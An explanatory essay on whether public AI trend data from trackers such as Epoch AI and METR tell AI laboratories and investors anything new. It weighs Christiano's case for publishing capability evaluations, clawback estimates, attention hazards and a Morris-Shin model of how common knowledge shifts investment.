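# Do public AI trend data and forecasts tell AI developers and investors anything new?

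## What do public AI trackers publish, and what is claimed about its effects?

A public AI tracker is an organisation or author that regularly publishes data or forecasts on AI progress for anyone to read. The two main trackers are nonprofits. Epoch AI collects figures on computing power, chips, data centres and the performance of AI models, and METR tests how well those models carry out long technical tasks.

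Defenders of public AI trackers say that AI companies and their investors already know most of what the trackers publish, so publication mostly helps regulators, journalists and others outside the industry. Critics think that good public charts of fast progress draw money and effort into AI, which makes powerful systems arrive sooner.

### What the trackers publish

Epoch AI began with a database of machine-learning models, which anyone can download. The database now lists more than 3,200 systems from 1950 to the present, with each one's training compute (the number of arithmetic operations used to train it), size, cost and hardware. Epoch estimates that the training compute of leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of four to six.

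Epoch also tracks AI hardware, including individual suppliers and sites. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the AI computing capacity the world adds each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, doubling every nine months, after roughly sixfold growth in 2023. Broadcom, which produces Google's custom AI chips, shipped about 65% more of them in its third fiscal quarter of 2026 than in its second, according to Epoch AI's *Publications*. Epoch's staff use satellite images and permits to study data centres. They estimate that Huawei's site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest data centre. Much of the raw material is public, and Epoch compiles it.

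Capability is harder to count than chips, and METR's answer is the time horizon, which turns a model's performance into a length of human working time. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, METR takes a set of self-contained tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and pays skilled professionals to attempt them. For most tasks, the geometric mean of their successful times becomes the task's length; for some, METR falls back on expert estimates. The AI model then makes six attempts at each task, and METR fits a logistic curve to the results. In its simplest form the predicted chance of success on a task of length t is

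p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where β sets how steeply success falls off as tasks get longer, and h is the 50% time horizon: put t = h and the chance is one half. The 80% horizon is the shorter length at which the same curve passes through 0.8, which works out at h / 4^(1/β).

METR's two-hour horizon refers to tasks that would take a new hire or freelancer with little knowledge of the project two hours. It doesn't mean that the model works alone for two hours, or that it can do whatever a person can do in that time. The model also doesn't have an even chance of success on every task of that length. METR put the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5 at about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks between 90 minutes and three hours, the model always succeeded on around a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

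The highest estimates have reached the limit of what METR's tasks can reliably measure. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, a model that the AI company Anthropic released in February 2026, and at least 16 hours for an early version of its Claude Mythos Preview. METR added the second figure to its chart in May 2026 with a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the tasks it was using. This is unsurprising because the suite described in METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) has only 31 tasks of eight hours or more, even after METR more than doubled their number. METR published its next round of measurements in November, in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). The new suite has much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot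 Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models kept improving exponentially on some kinds of work but did worse on work that required judgement. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful.

The growth rate of METR's time horizons seems more reliable than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked the analysis to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error as large as the spread between individual people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. METR has also had to correct its own figures, and its *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes a statistical fix that cut recent models' horizons by up to 20%. Equal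 proportional increases in the time horizon may also differ in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that difficulty for AI hardly changes between two-minute and thirty-minute tasks, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

Once the best AI models all score near 100% on a benchmark (a standard test for AI models), it can no longer rank them. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* describes an index that addresses this by combining nearly 40 benchmarks into one scale. Each model has one unknown ability θ, each benchmark has a difficulty b and a steepness a, and the model's expected score on the benchmark is σ(a(θ − b)), where σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. Epoch estimates all the unknowns at once. A model counts as more capable if it does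 well on hard benchmarks, and a benchmark counts as harder if capable models do badly on it. This lets Epoch compare two models even if they were never tested on the same benchmark. The units are arbitrary, and Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. It scores a model only if it has results from at least four benchmarks.

Bogaart and colleagues report that Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on Epoch AI's index, the ECI, when it was released on 9 November 2026. The previous high was 169, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Epoch AI estimates that the top score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first "reasoning" models came out, while models without that feature gained 6 points a year. When Epoch launched the index, a rise of about 5 points corresponded to a doubling of METR's time horizon. At that rate, 14 points a year means a doubling roughly every four months,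 which is also the pace that Newsroom America gives for METR's original plot. The agreement is somewhat reassuring, though both measures rely on the same sort of work. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found a speed-up in the ECI, in METR's horizon and in an index of mathematics tests, but not in a fourth measure. It warned that companies have focused their training on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer.

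The evidence outside those areas is less favorable. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from Epoch's own office, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, including the two at the top of the ECI. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that extrapolations of METR's chart badly overstate the length of real research task a model can manage, and that the gap is widening. He bases this on data that OpenAI and Google have released about their internal use of AI. If he is right, people who rely on the public charts alone could be misled, while the companies can check the charts against their own experience.

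Trackers also publish forecasts, which put dates or probabilities on what comes next. Some forecasters extend a measured curve, some survey a panel of experts and report the spread of their answers, and some write a scenario, a story of how events might unfold. A prominent scenario is *AI 2027*, from the AI Futures Project. TheZvi, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, recounts in *Quickly, There's No Time* that the group revised its timelines in November 2026, after METR had reported on how far AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic. TheZvi was a little exasperated that people had waited for METR before believing what the companies were already telling them.

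### Why Epoch publishes

Epoch AI's director, Jaime Sevilla, wrote in *What is Epoch?* (June 2025) that by default a few people who work closely on AI will hold most of the information about it, while policymakers, journalists, other industries and researchers outside the AI companies get "only a limited and delayed view". Economists call this an information asymmetry. Epoch publishes to narrow it, on the theory that people who know more about AI will on average make better decisions about it.

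Insiders almost certainly know more than public trackers do. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative when it examined AI's contribution to the company's research. So even a tracker with unusual access publishes less than it sees. Trackers also publish late. METR needs at least one to two weeks to measure a model, often more, and after its May 2026 update it still had no time horizon for several recent releases, including GPT-5.5.

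Sevilla claims that outsiders lack information that insiders have, which is a narrower argument than the one some defenders of trackers make on his behalf. He doesn't claim that insiders learn nothing from Epoch. That would be an odd claim, since he names AI developers among its intended readers, says that up-to-date trend data are crucial for investment decisions, and mentions AI companies and investment firms among its clients. The gap between outsiders and insiders can close while both groups learn something, so the asymmetry doesn't settle whether laboratories and investors gain much.

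### The charge that it speeds AI up

Some people who fear a catastrophe from AI think Epoch makes one more likely. They argue that it tells investors and policymakers that AI has enormous economic potential, shows developers which bottlenecks to work around, and gives them benchmarks to optimise for. If nobody yet knows how to make very capable AI safe, they believe this work leaves less time to find out.

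An investor who comes to believe in the prospect puts in capital, which buys chips and researchers. A company that learns that electricity will run short before chips do can sign power contracts earlier. Both effects depend on telling readers something new, so the reply "they know this anyway" would answer these two parts of the charge if it were true. A benchmark works differently, by giving developers a target and a score they can use to check whether a change to a model helped. Epoch's best-known benchmark is FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems that OpenAI commissioned and paid for, so OpenAI presumably did not have it already. In June 2025, OpenAI was also the only AI company with access to the problems. Sevilla said this arrangement had diminished confidence in OpenAI's results, and he promised fairer access to future benchmarks.

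Sevilla grants that some of Epoch's work, such as FrontierMath and a paper on distributed training (training one model across separate sites), plausibly speeds up AI, and he accepts this in exchange for better public evidence. Epoch AI officially calls itself "decidedly neutral" on whether advancing AI will benefit society, and says it will take on projects that advance or slow AI so long as their main purpose is public understanding.

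This is candid, but a test of purpose doesn't measure how much a project speeds up AI. A well-intentioned project could bring dangerous systems forward by a day or by a year. Neither Epoch nor its critics give a figure for the acceleration effect, meaning the amount of time by which a publication brings more capable AI forward.

Speeding AI up by a few months could matter a great deal to people who expect superintelligence soon. TheZvi thinks there is a substantial chance that AI able to fully automate AI research will arrive in 2027, says he has seen no plan that would make such an early arrival likely to go well, and concludes that "we need more time". He reports that Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher, wants a pause until alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend) and security are in much better shape. Someone who expects AI to cure diseases or make people much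 richer will see a delay of the same length as harmful to everyone who has to wait. Epoch's own staff are split on the matter. Whether publication speeds AI up doesn't depend on which side is right.

### Two meanings of "replaceable"

Defenders often say that a tracker's output is replaceable, which can mean two things. Audience replaceability is how far a given reader already has the information, or would soon get it from a private source. Publisher replaceability is how far another public source would supply the information if this one did not. For example, Google presumably knows how many chips it ordered from Broadcom, whether or not Epoch publishes a figure for Broadcom's shipments. A legislator's aide doesn't, and whether the aide could find out without Epoch depends on whether someone else publishes the number. Sevilla thinks that no other organisation fills quite the same niche as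 Epoch, though he names a few that do similar work, including Our World in Data and the AI benchmarking company Artificial Analysis.

Publication can fail to tell a reader anything new for two different reasons, which are easily confused. The reader might have the fact anyway through a private route, with probability A, or another public source might supply it, with probability P. If the two are independent, the chance that publication changes what the reader knows is (1 − A)(1 − P). As an example with invented numbers, let A be 0.95 for an AI laboratory and 0.1 for a journalist, and let P be 0.5 for both. Publication then has a 2.5% chance of telling the laboratory something new and a 45% chance of telling the journalist something new. If P rises to 0.9, the chances fall to 0.5% and 9%, but the journalist is still 18 times as likely to learn something.

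If someone else would have published the same information anyway, a tracker adds neither the harm nor the benefit of publishing it. Only a difference in A between audiences can support the claim that trackers inform the public without doing much for the industry. Even then, the effect depends on what readers can do with what they learn, as well as their chance of learning something. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic alone was spending on computing at an annual rate of close to $40 billion, according to Epoch AI. A small chance of shifting a budget of that size could matter more than a large chance of improving a newspaper article.

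## How does the argument from existing knowledge work?

Paul Christiano made the fullest case for publishing this kind of information in a 2023 essay, which he wrote at the request of ARC Evals, now called METR. He had a stake in the answer because ARC Evals was then part of the Alignment Research Center, which he ran, and an old METR home page lists him as an adviser. He says he encouraged the group's work because he already believed that measuring dangerous capabilities did much more good than harm.

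The essay is mainly about language-model agents, programs that use a language model to take a series of actions towards a goal. Christiano wanted evaluators to share their test tasks, their results, what the agents do well and badly, and even small design improvements that are hard to separate from the results. METR's time horizon fits that description closely, but Epoch's figures on chip sales and data centres don't. Parts of the argument are weaker for hardware.

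### The premises

Christiano's case that publication speeds AI up only a little, and helps with risk a lot, has four main premises:

1. People who work with language models already have a strong intuitive picture of what the models can and can't do, so explicit evidence is worth most to people outside the field.
2. The people most responsible for making AI progress faster are the least sensitive to that evidence.
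3. Those people already push so hard that they face diminishing returns. Chips, money and trained scientists hold them back, so getting more people excited adds less and less speed.
4. Policy, both in governments and inside AI companies, responds more to clarity and consensus than the pace of research does.

He makes what he calls a "wild guess" that the benefits of sharing are 5 to 10 times as large as the harm from the acceleration. This depends on his belief that realistic gains in understanding could cut the risk from AI by tens of percent, which he admits is hard to quantify. Someone who agrees with him about everything else but thinks the reduction in risk is a tenth as large would estimate the benefits at 0.5 to 1 times the harm.

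Christiano had another reason, which most public trackers can't use. He thought language-model agents were an unusually safe route to powerful AI because they work through steps that people can read, so he didn't much mind speeding up their development. Oliver Habryka objected in the comments that developers would instead train agents end to end on complicated tasks, making them harder to check. Habryka still thought sharing information about capabilities was good overall, and Christiano agreed with another commenter that the case for sharing doesn't depend on agents being safe.

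Practitioners surely know their current models better than outsiders do, but some of their largest decisions depend on how much demand there will be for the next ones, which they don't know. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) explains that AI laboratories often have to buy computing capacity before they know how much their customers will want. If they buy too much, their margins shrink, and if they buy too little, they can't serve their customers. A good public forecast could therefore change how much capacity a company orders, even if its staff use the best models every day.

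Practitioners also don't know everything about each other. According to the website Globaia, Anthropic said the material it redacted from METR's assessment of Anthropic's research could accelerate other developers. Anthropic may have had commercial motives too, but its stated reason only makes sense if rivals would have learned something from the material. This is weak evidence about public charts, though, because nobody outside Anthropic could have compiled what was redacted.

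The first premise is also in some tension with the benefits Christiano expects. He says that a developer who underestimates its own models will spend too little on securing them, and that better information would help. If developers already know what their models can do, publication can't correct them much. Both claims could hold if the staff who use a model every day know its abilities and the executives who set the security budget don't. But those executives also decide how much computing power to buy, so informing them could speed up AI development too.

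It's unclear how insensitive the people pushing AI hardest are to this kind of evidence. In *The most important graph in AI right now*, an interview recorded in February 2025, the host Rob Wiblin told METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, that people in AI companies had seen METR's results and were "flipping out", while policymakers hadn't reacted nearly as strongly. Barnes agreed. This supports Christiano's view that policymakers had more left to learn. It fits less well with the idea that insiders ignore such evidence, although they may have been reacting as much to what they saw at work as to METR's results.

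### Where investors fit in

Christiano accepts that better information can speed up AI in two ways. People who have underestimated AI models may invest more once they learn how capable the models are, and researchers who understand the models' limitations may make faster progress. He thinks most of the effect comes through interest and investment, since recent progress has come mainly from larger scale and general gains in efficiency. This is a problem for the argument from existing knowledge, because most investors don't build or test language models, and the intuitions of people who do can't show that investors have nothing to learn.

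For investors, then, Christiano has to rely more on diminishing returns. If chips, electricity and skilled people limit the pace of AI, one more enthusiastic investor makes little difference. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) lends this some support. It looked at Anthropic's expansion and concluded that financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to growth in frontier computing. But The Information's account of a panel with executives from Nebius, CoreWeave and Lambda, which rent out AI computing power, describes capital rather than computing power as the emerging bottleneck. Both could be right if a leading laboratory can raise money more easily than a smaller cloud company. In that case, a persuasive public chart would matter most to the smaller companies and their lenders.

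Christiano also thinks people exaggerate how much any one cause affects the pace of AI. The causes of progress include researchers, chips, funding, commercial demand and good ideas. If people blame media attention, a popular product and a published evaluation each for a large part of the speed-up, the parts soon add up to far more than 100%. This is a good reason to doubt the more extreme accusations against trackers, but it doesn't show that their effect is negligible.

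### Can clear evidence help if nobody has a plan?

The claim about policy depends on someone putting the evidence to good use. Ajeya Cotra, who worked at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, surveyed people about the trade-off before she funded new measurements of what language models can do. She wrote to 47 relatively senior people who had worked full-time for years on reducing catastrophic risk from AI, and 30 replied (*Survey on the acceleration risks of our new RFPs*, 2023). Eleven were positive about the funding, 14 leaned positive, four had no idea and one leaned negative.

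Cotra had told the respondents that she expected the work to bring superhuman AI sooner, and that she thought the benefits outweighed this harm. So their replies support the view that measurement is worth the acceleration, but don't show that the acceleration is small. The replies also aren't independent of Christiano's essay, because he was one of the respondents and, as Cotra disclosed, is married to her.

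Nate Soares, one of the four who had no idea, doubted that the benefits would materialize. He saw no workable plan for what to do once dangerous capabilities appeared, and he thought evaluations had a good chance of giving people a false sense of security. If he is right, clearer information could lead to lost time and very little benefit, even if laboratories learned almost nothing from it.

### The clawback calculation

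Christiano also argues that some of the time lost to acceleration is regained later. In 2023 companies were spending billions on scaling up language models, and he thought much less money was going into agents. If so, there were easy improvements that nobody had made yet, and companies would make them quickly once the incentives grew. Making some of them early speeds up progress at first but leaves fewer easy gains for later. The clawback is the part of the early speed-up that is lost this way.

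Let c be the number of days that come back later for each day of acceleration now. Let v be how much a later day is worth for reducing risk, compared with a day now. The net effect of one day of acceleration is then

−1 + c × v

Christiano guesses that the clawback, c, is 0.5 and v is about 2, which gives −1 + 0.5 × 2 = 0. The world loses a day now and gets back half a day that is worth twice as much. He is sympathetic to clawbacks from 0 to 0.9, and the answer changes from negative to positive over that range. A clawback of 0.2 gives −1 + 0.2 × 2 = −0.6, so each day of acceleration does as much harm as losing 0.6 of a day now. A clawback of 0.9 gives −1 + 0.9 × 2 = +0.8, which would make acceleration helpful.

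Christiano thinks later days are worth more because researchers will be able to study systems that are closer to the dangerous ones, and because governments respond to what AI can actually do. For policy, he thought a day in 2023 was worth far more than two days a few years earlier, and he expected that value to double several more times. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* similarly suggests that political will might change dramatically once AI starts to transform the world. However, as a commenter pointed out, Christiano has to assume that the next big jump in capabilities won't be the catastrophic one, because if it is, the days that were supposed to be regained later will be worthless.

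In a footnote, Christiano adds a condition that makes the calculation much worse for hardware spending. The clawback has to average zero over all forms of progress, because moving everything forward by one day would make powerful AI arrive exactly one day sooner. He expects the clawback to be positive in neglected areas, because they can expand easily later, and negative in heavily funded ones. He puts software progress and investment specific to machine learning above zero, and improvements in the quantity and quality of computing power well below.

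With a negative clawback, a day of acceleration now leads to more acceleration later. Christiano gives no figure for computing power, so the −0.5 in this table is invented. The column in which later days are worth four times as much is also invented.

| Clawback (c) | Net effect if v = 2 | Net effect if v = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | −2.0 | −3.0 |
| 0 | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| 0.2 | −0.6 | −0.2 |
| 0.5 | 0 | +1.0 |
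| 0.9 | +0.8 | +2.6 |

Making later days more valuable helps Christiano's case only when the clawback is positive. When it's negative, the acceleration takes away more of the days that matter most. This is a serious problem for applying his calculation to investors, because so much of their money goes into chips and data centres. Capital spending on AI is approaching $1 trillion a year, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*.

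### Does buying chips early slow later growth?

Christiano describes one way that spending on hardware could have a positive clawback. If AI laboratories buy all the available GPUs (the chips most often used for AI) today, they can train bigger models next year. To grow further, they have to wait for the chipmaker TSMC to produce more GPUs, and after that for new factories to be built. Each step is slower than the last, so buying early leaves only slower growth for later.

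This can be consistent with his footnote, because buying existing chips is different from paying for more to be made. If a laboratory takes chips away from other uses, it can't divert those same chips again later. But if its orders persuade a manufacturer to build another factory, the supply of chips is larger for years afterwards, and a negative clawback makes much more sense.

Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates how long it takes to get more computing power. Renting chips takes almost no time, buying up to $1 billion worth takes about half a year, building a data centre takes one to two years, and building a new cutting-edge chip factory takes four to five years. Epoch's best guess is that each tenfold increase in the scale of computing adds about a year to the wait.

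These estimates support Christiano's point that growth gets harder. But a long lead time doesn't by itself cancel the time gained by starting earlier. If a factory takes five years to build, starting a month earlier means it opens a month earlier, and later steps don't need to take a month longer as a result.

Sales figures are also inconclusive. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that growth in the computing power of AI chips sold has slowed since 2023. This may have happened because buyers had used up the easy growth, or simply because the 2023 surge was too fast to last. The largest buyers now spend tens of billions of dollars, and Epoch's estimates suggest that spending on this scale requires very large data centres, new power plants and upgraded chip factories. Christiano's footnote therefore seems a better guide to investor-driven spending today than his remark about GPUs.

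Early spending also changes what happens once AI can do AI research. *An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research* considers overhangs, or unused room for rapid growth, in investment, hardware efficiency and software efficiency. It concludes that shrinking one overhang increases the others. If powerful AI is close, more investment now could make take-off much faster, because developers could run more AI systems as researchers from the start. So early spending may leave less room to raise spending later but still shorten the most dangerous period.

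### Adding up the audiences

The argument from existing knowledge has to be tested separately for each group of readers. A simple way is to estimate how many days a publication would speed up AI if everything in it were new to the group, then multiply that by the share that is new. That share corresponds to one minus audience replaceability. The numbers in this table are invented.

| Audience | Speed-up if wholly new | Share that is new | Resulting speed-up |
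|---|---|---|---|
| AI laboratories | 20 days | 5% | 1 day |
| Investors | 30 days | 30% | 9 days |
| Chip and power firms | 10 days | 20% | 2 days |
| Total | | | 12 days |

In this example, the laboratories know 95% of the information, and the publication still brings AI forward by 12 days. Most of that comes from investors. If only 10% of the information is new to investors, they contribute 3 days and the total falls to 6. If 60% is new to them, they contribute 18 days and the total rises to 21. Doubling the share that is new to laboratories, from 5% to 10%, adds only one day. With numbers like these, finding out what investors know is much more useful than showing again that laboratories are well informed.

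The 30 days for investors could easily be wrong too. If a shortage of chips or electricity holds AI back, even completely new information might lead investors to speed it up by only 5 days. They would then contribute 1.5 days, for a total of 4.5. The effect would also be smaller if much of the extra money went elsewhere, and Epoch thinks most AI computing power probably doesn't go to frontier AI. If there were also a 50% chance that someone else would have published the same thing at the same time, the expected speed-up would be halved, for example from 12 days to 6.

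The clawback may help very little here. Suppose the laboratories' one day comes entirely from better software and the other 11 days come entirely from more computing power. With Christiano's clawback of 0.5 and later days worth twice as much, the software day causes no net loss. The other 11 days cause a net loss of 11 days if their clawback is zero, and 22 if it is −0.5. This is a pessimistic case, because some of the investors' money would pay for researchers and software, but Christiano's more favourable numbers apply to only a small part of the total.

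A critic could accept all of this and still support publication. If publication shortened preparation time by 12 days, then under Christiano's ratio of 5 to 10, having better-informed governments, companies and citizens would need to reduce risk as much as 60 to 120 extra days of preparation would. That might happen if the information led to a good law or prevented a reckless release, but it seems much less likely if another chart only confirmed what officials had already read.

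### What would have happened anyway?

One commenter under Christiano's post argued that the first question should be whether people would have done the same thing anyway. The commenter's example was ChaosGPT, an agent that an anonymous user had told to destroy humanity. If people were going to build such an agent soon, the commenter thought, carefully testing something similar first was clearly an improvement, but building a better version than users would have tried, or building it much sooner, was probably a bad idea. The commenter admitted that many cases fall in between, because nobody can be sure in advance what people will try.

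ARC Evals' *Managing risks of our own work* reports that Toran Bruce Richards took inspiration for Auto-GPT, an early AI agent, from a description of the group's tests in the document OpenAI released about GPT-4's safety. ARC Evals thinks a similar project would probably have appeared soon anyway, partly because LangChain, a toolkit for building such programs, had developed independently before the group published its work. Similarly, Christiano says that several people independently discovered that GPT-3 could reason step by step within two months of its release, and that people at OpenAI had discussed the idea before training the model.

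These examples suggest that publishing an idea often affects who acts on it first more than whether anyone acts on it. They don't show how much time publication saved, and ARC Evals didn't treat them as proof that publication was harmless. On average, its staff were sympathetic to Christiano's arguments but less confident in them than he was. The group's best guess was that fuller publication would have reduced risk, but some reviewers had significant concerns. It therefore removed complete transcripts and detailed accounts of the agents' strengths and weaknesses from its 2023 report.

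The commenter also warned that counterfactuals are harder to judge when the players act on what they expect from one another. Every major laboratory might build something dangerous because it expects the others to build it anyway. Each would be right that stopping alone would change nothing, even though all of them would have stopped if they had expected the others to. The commenter didn't think this applied to ChaosGPT, or to most cases, because somebody outside the major laboratories would usually build the thing regardless. That reasoning is less convincing for models that cost billions of dollars to train, which only a few companies can afford. For those models, a public chart might matter by changing what each company expects its rivals to do. Formal models of races and common knowledge make this possibility more precise.

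Another commenter worried that laboratories would compete for the best result on ARC Evals' tests, and suggested publishing only the highest score on each task, without naming the model. The reply was that ARC Evals had published only how many agents completed each task, which also made it harder to compare models. METR's time-horizon chart now shows each model's score, so companies can easily see who is ahead.

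## Can publishing a fact matter when insiders already know it?

A company can change what it expects of its rivals even when nobody learns anything about the technology. So a public chart might affect companies that already have every number in it.

### From having a fact to common knowledge

An investor may have received a newsletter reporting the finding that AI time horizons double roughly every four months, but never opened it. She may also have read the figure and not believed it, like the people who exasperated TheZvi by waiting for METR.

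Someone who believes a fact may still be unable to cite it. A friend at an AI lab might convince a fund manager that progress is fast, but the manager can't cite a private conversation to an investment committee. The manager could much more easily show the committee a published chart.

A fact is common knowledge only if everyone knows it, knows that the others know it, and so on. Suppose three lenders are considering a data centre that is worthless unless all three fund it, and each has privately read the same confidential forecast of strong demand. None knows whether the others have seen it, so each may hold back. If a newspaper that all three read prints the forecast, they may go ahead, although none has learned anything new about demand.

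The formula (1 − A)(1 − P) counts only readers who learn something new. But publication could also affect whether a reader who already has the fact believes it, can cite it, or expects other people to act on it.

### Attention hazards

In *Information Hazards*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011) describes "attention hazards" as another way old information can do harm. Merely drawing attention to especially potent ideas or data can increase risk, even if they are already "known".

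Bostrom reasons that someone who wants to do harm has countless options and has to work out which are the most promising, so pointing to a few good ones saves them a lot of work. For example, if a country's public discussion of defence concentrates on viral attacks, an enemy may conclude that viruses are a better weapon to look into than explosives or chemicals. Bostrom listed ways true information can do harm, but he didn't estimate how common or serious they are.

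AI laboratories already focus on AI, but a tracker could help them choose which bottleneck to work on next. Investors have a much wider choice, with thousands of companies in hundreds of industries. A chart that rises steeply every few months could easily move AI up their list, even if every point on it was already public. But legislators also have too many issues to follow, so a tracker's ability to draw attention creates both the hazard and much of the benefit that defenders of trackers hope for.

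Withholding information can attract attention too. Bostrom points out that an adversary who notices an attempt to hide an idea may infer that the idea is valuable. He also notes that the British government made *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book, a bestseller in the 1980s by trying to ban it. When Anthropic redacted METR's assessment of its research, rivals could at least infer that there was something worth finding.

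### Why public information gets extra weight

In *Social Value of Public Information* (2002), the economists Morris and Shin model people who want to be right and also to match what others do. They had financial markets and central banks in mind, but the model also fits companies deciding how many AI chips to order.

Each company has two estimates of the right number. One is public, and everyone knows that everyone has seen it. The other is private, and its errors are independent of everyone else's. The precision of an estimate is one divided by the variance of its error, so a more precise estimate has less noise. Let a be the precision of the public estimate, b the precision of each private one, and r the strength of the wish to match, between 0 and 1. Each company then chooses

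order = (1 − r) × (its best guess of the right number) + r × (its best guess of the average order)

Morris and Shin show that this has only one equilibrium, in which each company gives the public estimate a weight of

a / (a + b(1 − r))

and its private estimate the rest. Suppose a = 1 and b = 4, so the private estimates are four times as precise. With no wish to match, r = 0 and the public estimate gets a weight of 1/5 = 0.2, exactly its share of the total precision. With r = 0.75, the weight rises to 1 / (1 + 4 × 0.25) = 0.5.

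Suppose the public estimate is 100,000 chips and one company's private estimate is 200,000. The company's best guess of the right number is 0.2 × 100,000 + 0.8 × 200,000 = 180,000. But it expects the other companies' guesses to average only 164,000, because they have all seen the low public figure and its own high figure may be partly a fluke. It expects them to think the average guess is lower still, at about 151,000. Each further step of guessing about guesses moves closer to the public figure. A company that cares a lot about matching the others has to take these steps into account, so it orders 150,000.

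A small change to this example separates the effect of common knowledge from that of new information. Suppose every company had bought the 100,000 figure privately and believed that nobody else had seen it. Each would still use the figure to estimate how many chips it needs, but wouldn't expect it to lower the others' orders, so the company with the private estimate of 200,000 would order 180,000. If a tracker then published the figure, that order would fall to 150,000. No company would have learned anything new about how many chips it needs, so common knowledge alone would have reduced the order by 30,000 chips.

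This is the best theoretical reason to think that publishing a fact may matter even when insiders already know it. Here the public figure was lower than the private one, so publishing it reduced spending. A tracker could likewise slow investment if its estimates are more cautious than the industry's, or speed it up if they are more optimistic.

The effect shrinks when private information is very good. If b = 100, the public estimate gets a weight of about 1% without a wish to match, and about 4% with r = 0.75. The wish to match can multiply the weight by at most 1/(1 − r), which is 4 when r = 0.75. A laboratory that knows its own model very precisely therefore has little reason to care about METR's estimate of it. It probably knows much less about future demand or its rivals' plans, so a public estimate of those could affect it much more.

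It's also unclear how much AI companies and investors want to match each other. A lender has reason to fund a project that other lenders will fund, and a start-up investor needs later investors to share her enthusiasm. But if everybody orders chips at once, prices rise and there may later be a glut, so a company can also gain by doing the opposite of what others do. Morris and Shin find that people who want to differ from others rely more on their private information. If that wish is as strong as the wish to match was in the example, the weight they give the public estimate falls from 20% to 12.5%. Angeletos and Pavan's *Efficient Use of Information and Social Value of Information* (2007) also finds, for a wider class of economic models, that people react more strongly to public information when their actions reinforce each other, and that this makes the whole economy more volatile.

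Morris and Shin add that people who rely on a public signal have less reason to pay for private research. This complicates the idea of audience replaceability, because an investor who reads Epoch for free may have no private source today but might have paid for private research if Epoch didn't exist.

### When does more public information do harm?

In Morris and Shin's model, people do well as a group when their actions are close to the truth. Matching others' actions adds nothing for the group, because what one person gains by guessing them correctly, someone else loses. Giving too much weight to the public estimate therefore hurts the group, because everyone makes the same mistake when the estimate is wrong. This table shows the average squared error of people's actions when b = 4 and r = 0.75.

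| Precision of public estimate (a) | Weight on public estimate | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no public estimate) | 0 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.17 |

A poor public estimate makes things worse than having none, and a good one makes them better. Many readers took the paper as an argument for central banks to say less. Svensson (2006), in a comment also titled *Social Value of Public Information*, replied that this gets the result backwards, because harm requires very special conditions. Making the public estimate slightly more precise does harm only if

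a/b < (2r − 1)(1 − r)

The right-hand side is at most 1/8, which it reaches when r = 0.75. So a more precise public estimate can do harm only if people care more about matching than about being right, and the public estimate has more than eight times the noise of each private one. In the worked example a/b is 1/4, so a more precise public estimate would help.

Even so, the public estimate in the example is worse than none, because the average squared error is 0.31 with it and 0.25 without it. A public estimate is better than none only if a exceeds b(2r − 1), which is 2 here. Svensson accepts that this second threshold exists but thinks the comparison is unrealistic because some public information is always available. That is also true of AI, since companies announce their own results and spending plans.

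Morris, Shin and Tong accepted Svensson's conclusions in their reply. They noted that the second threshold can be high when r is close to 1, and said that whether a public signal is precise enough to justify disclosure depends on context.

Svensson's defence of publication applies less well to AI trackers than to central banks. It relies partly on central banks spending far more on economic data than any private agent does, and he cites research showing that the Federal Reserve's forecasts beat private ones. METR doesn't have this advantage over a laboratory studying its own models, though Epoch may well have it over a small investor with no research staff. The defence therefore works best for the readers who know the least, but they are also the most likely to change what they do.

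Another weakness is that the private estimates may not be independent. A bank's analysts can use the same permits, satellite images and benchmark scores as Epoch. If a permit overstates the size of a data centre, both may make the same mistake, and their agreement will look like confirmation. Morris and colleagues give an example in which a public body has two sources, and an error in one of them also affects everybody's private information. If that error is twice as large in the public body's source as in the private information, the average squared error is 0.39 when the body uses both sources and 0.35 when it ignores the source with the shared error, even though ignoring it makes the published estimate less precise. Svensson thought it more reasonable to assume that the error is equally large in both places, in which case using both sources lowers the average squared error to 0.20.

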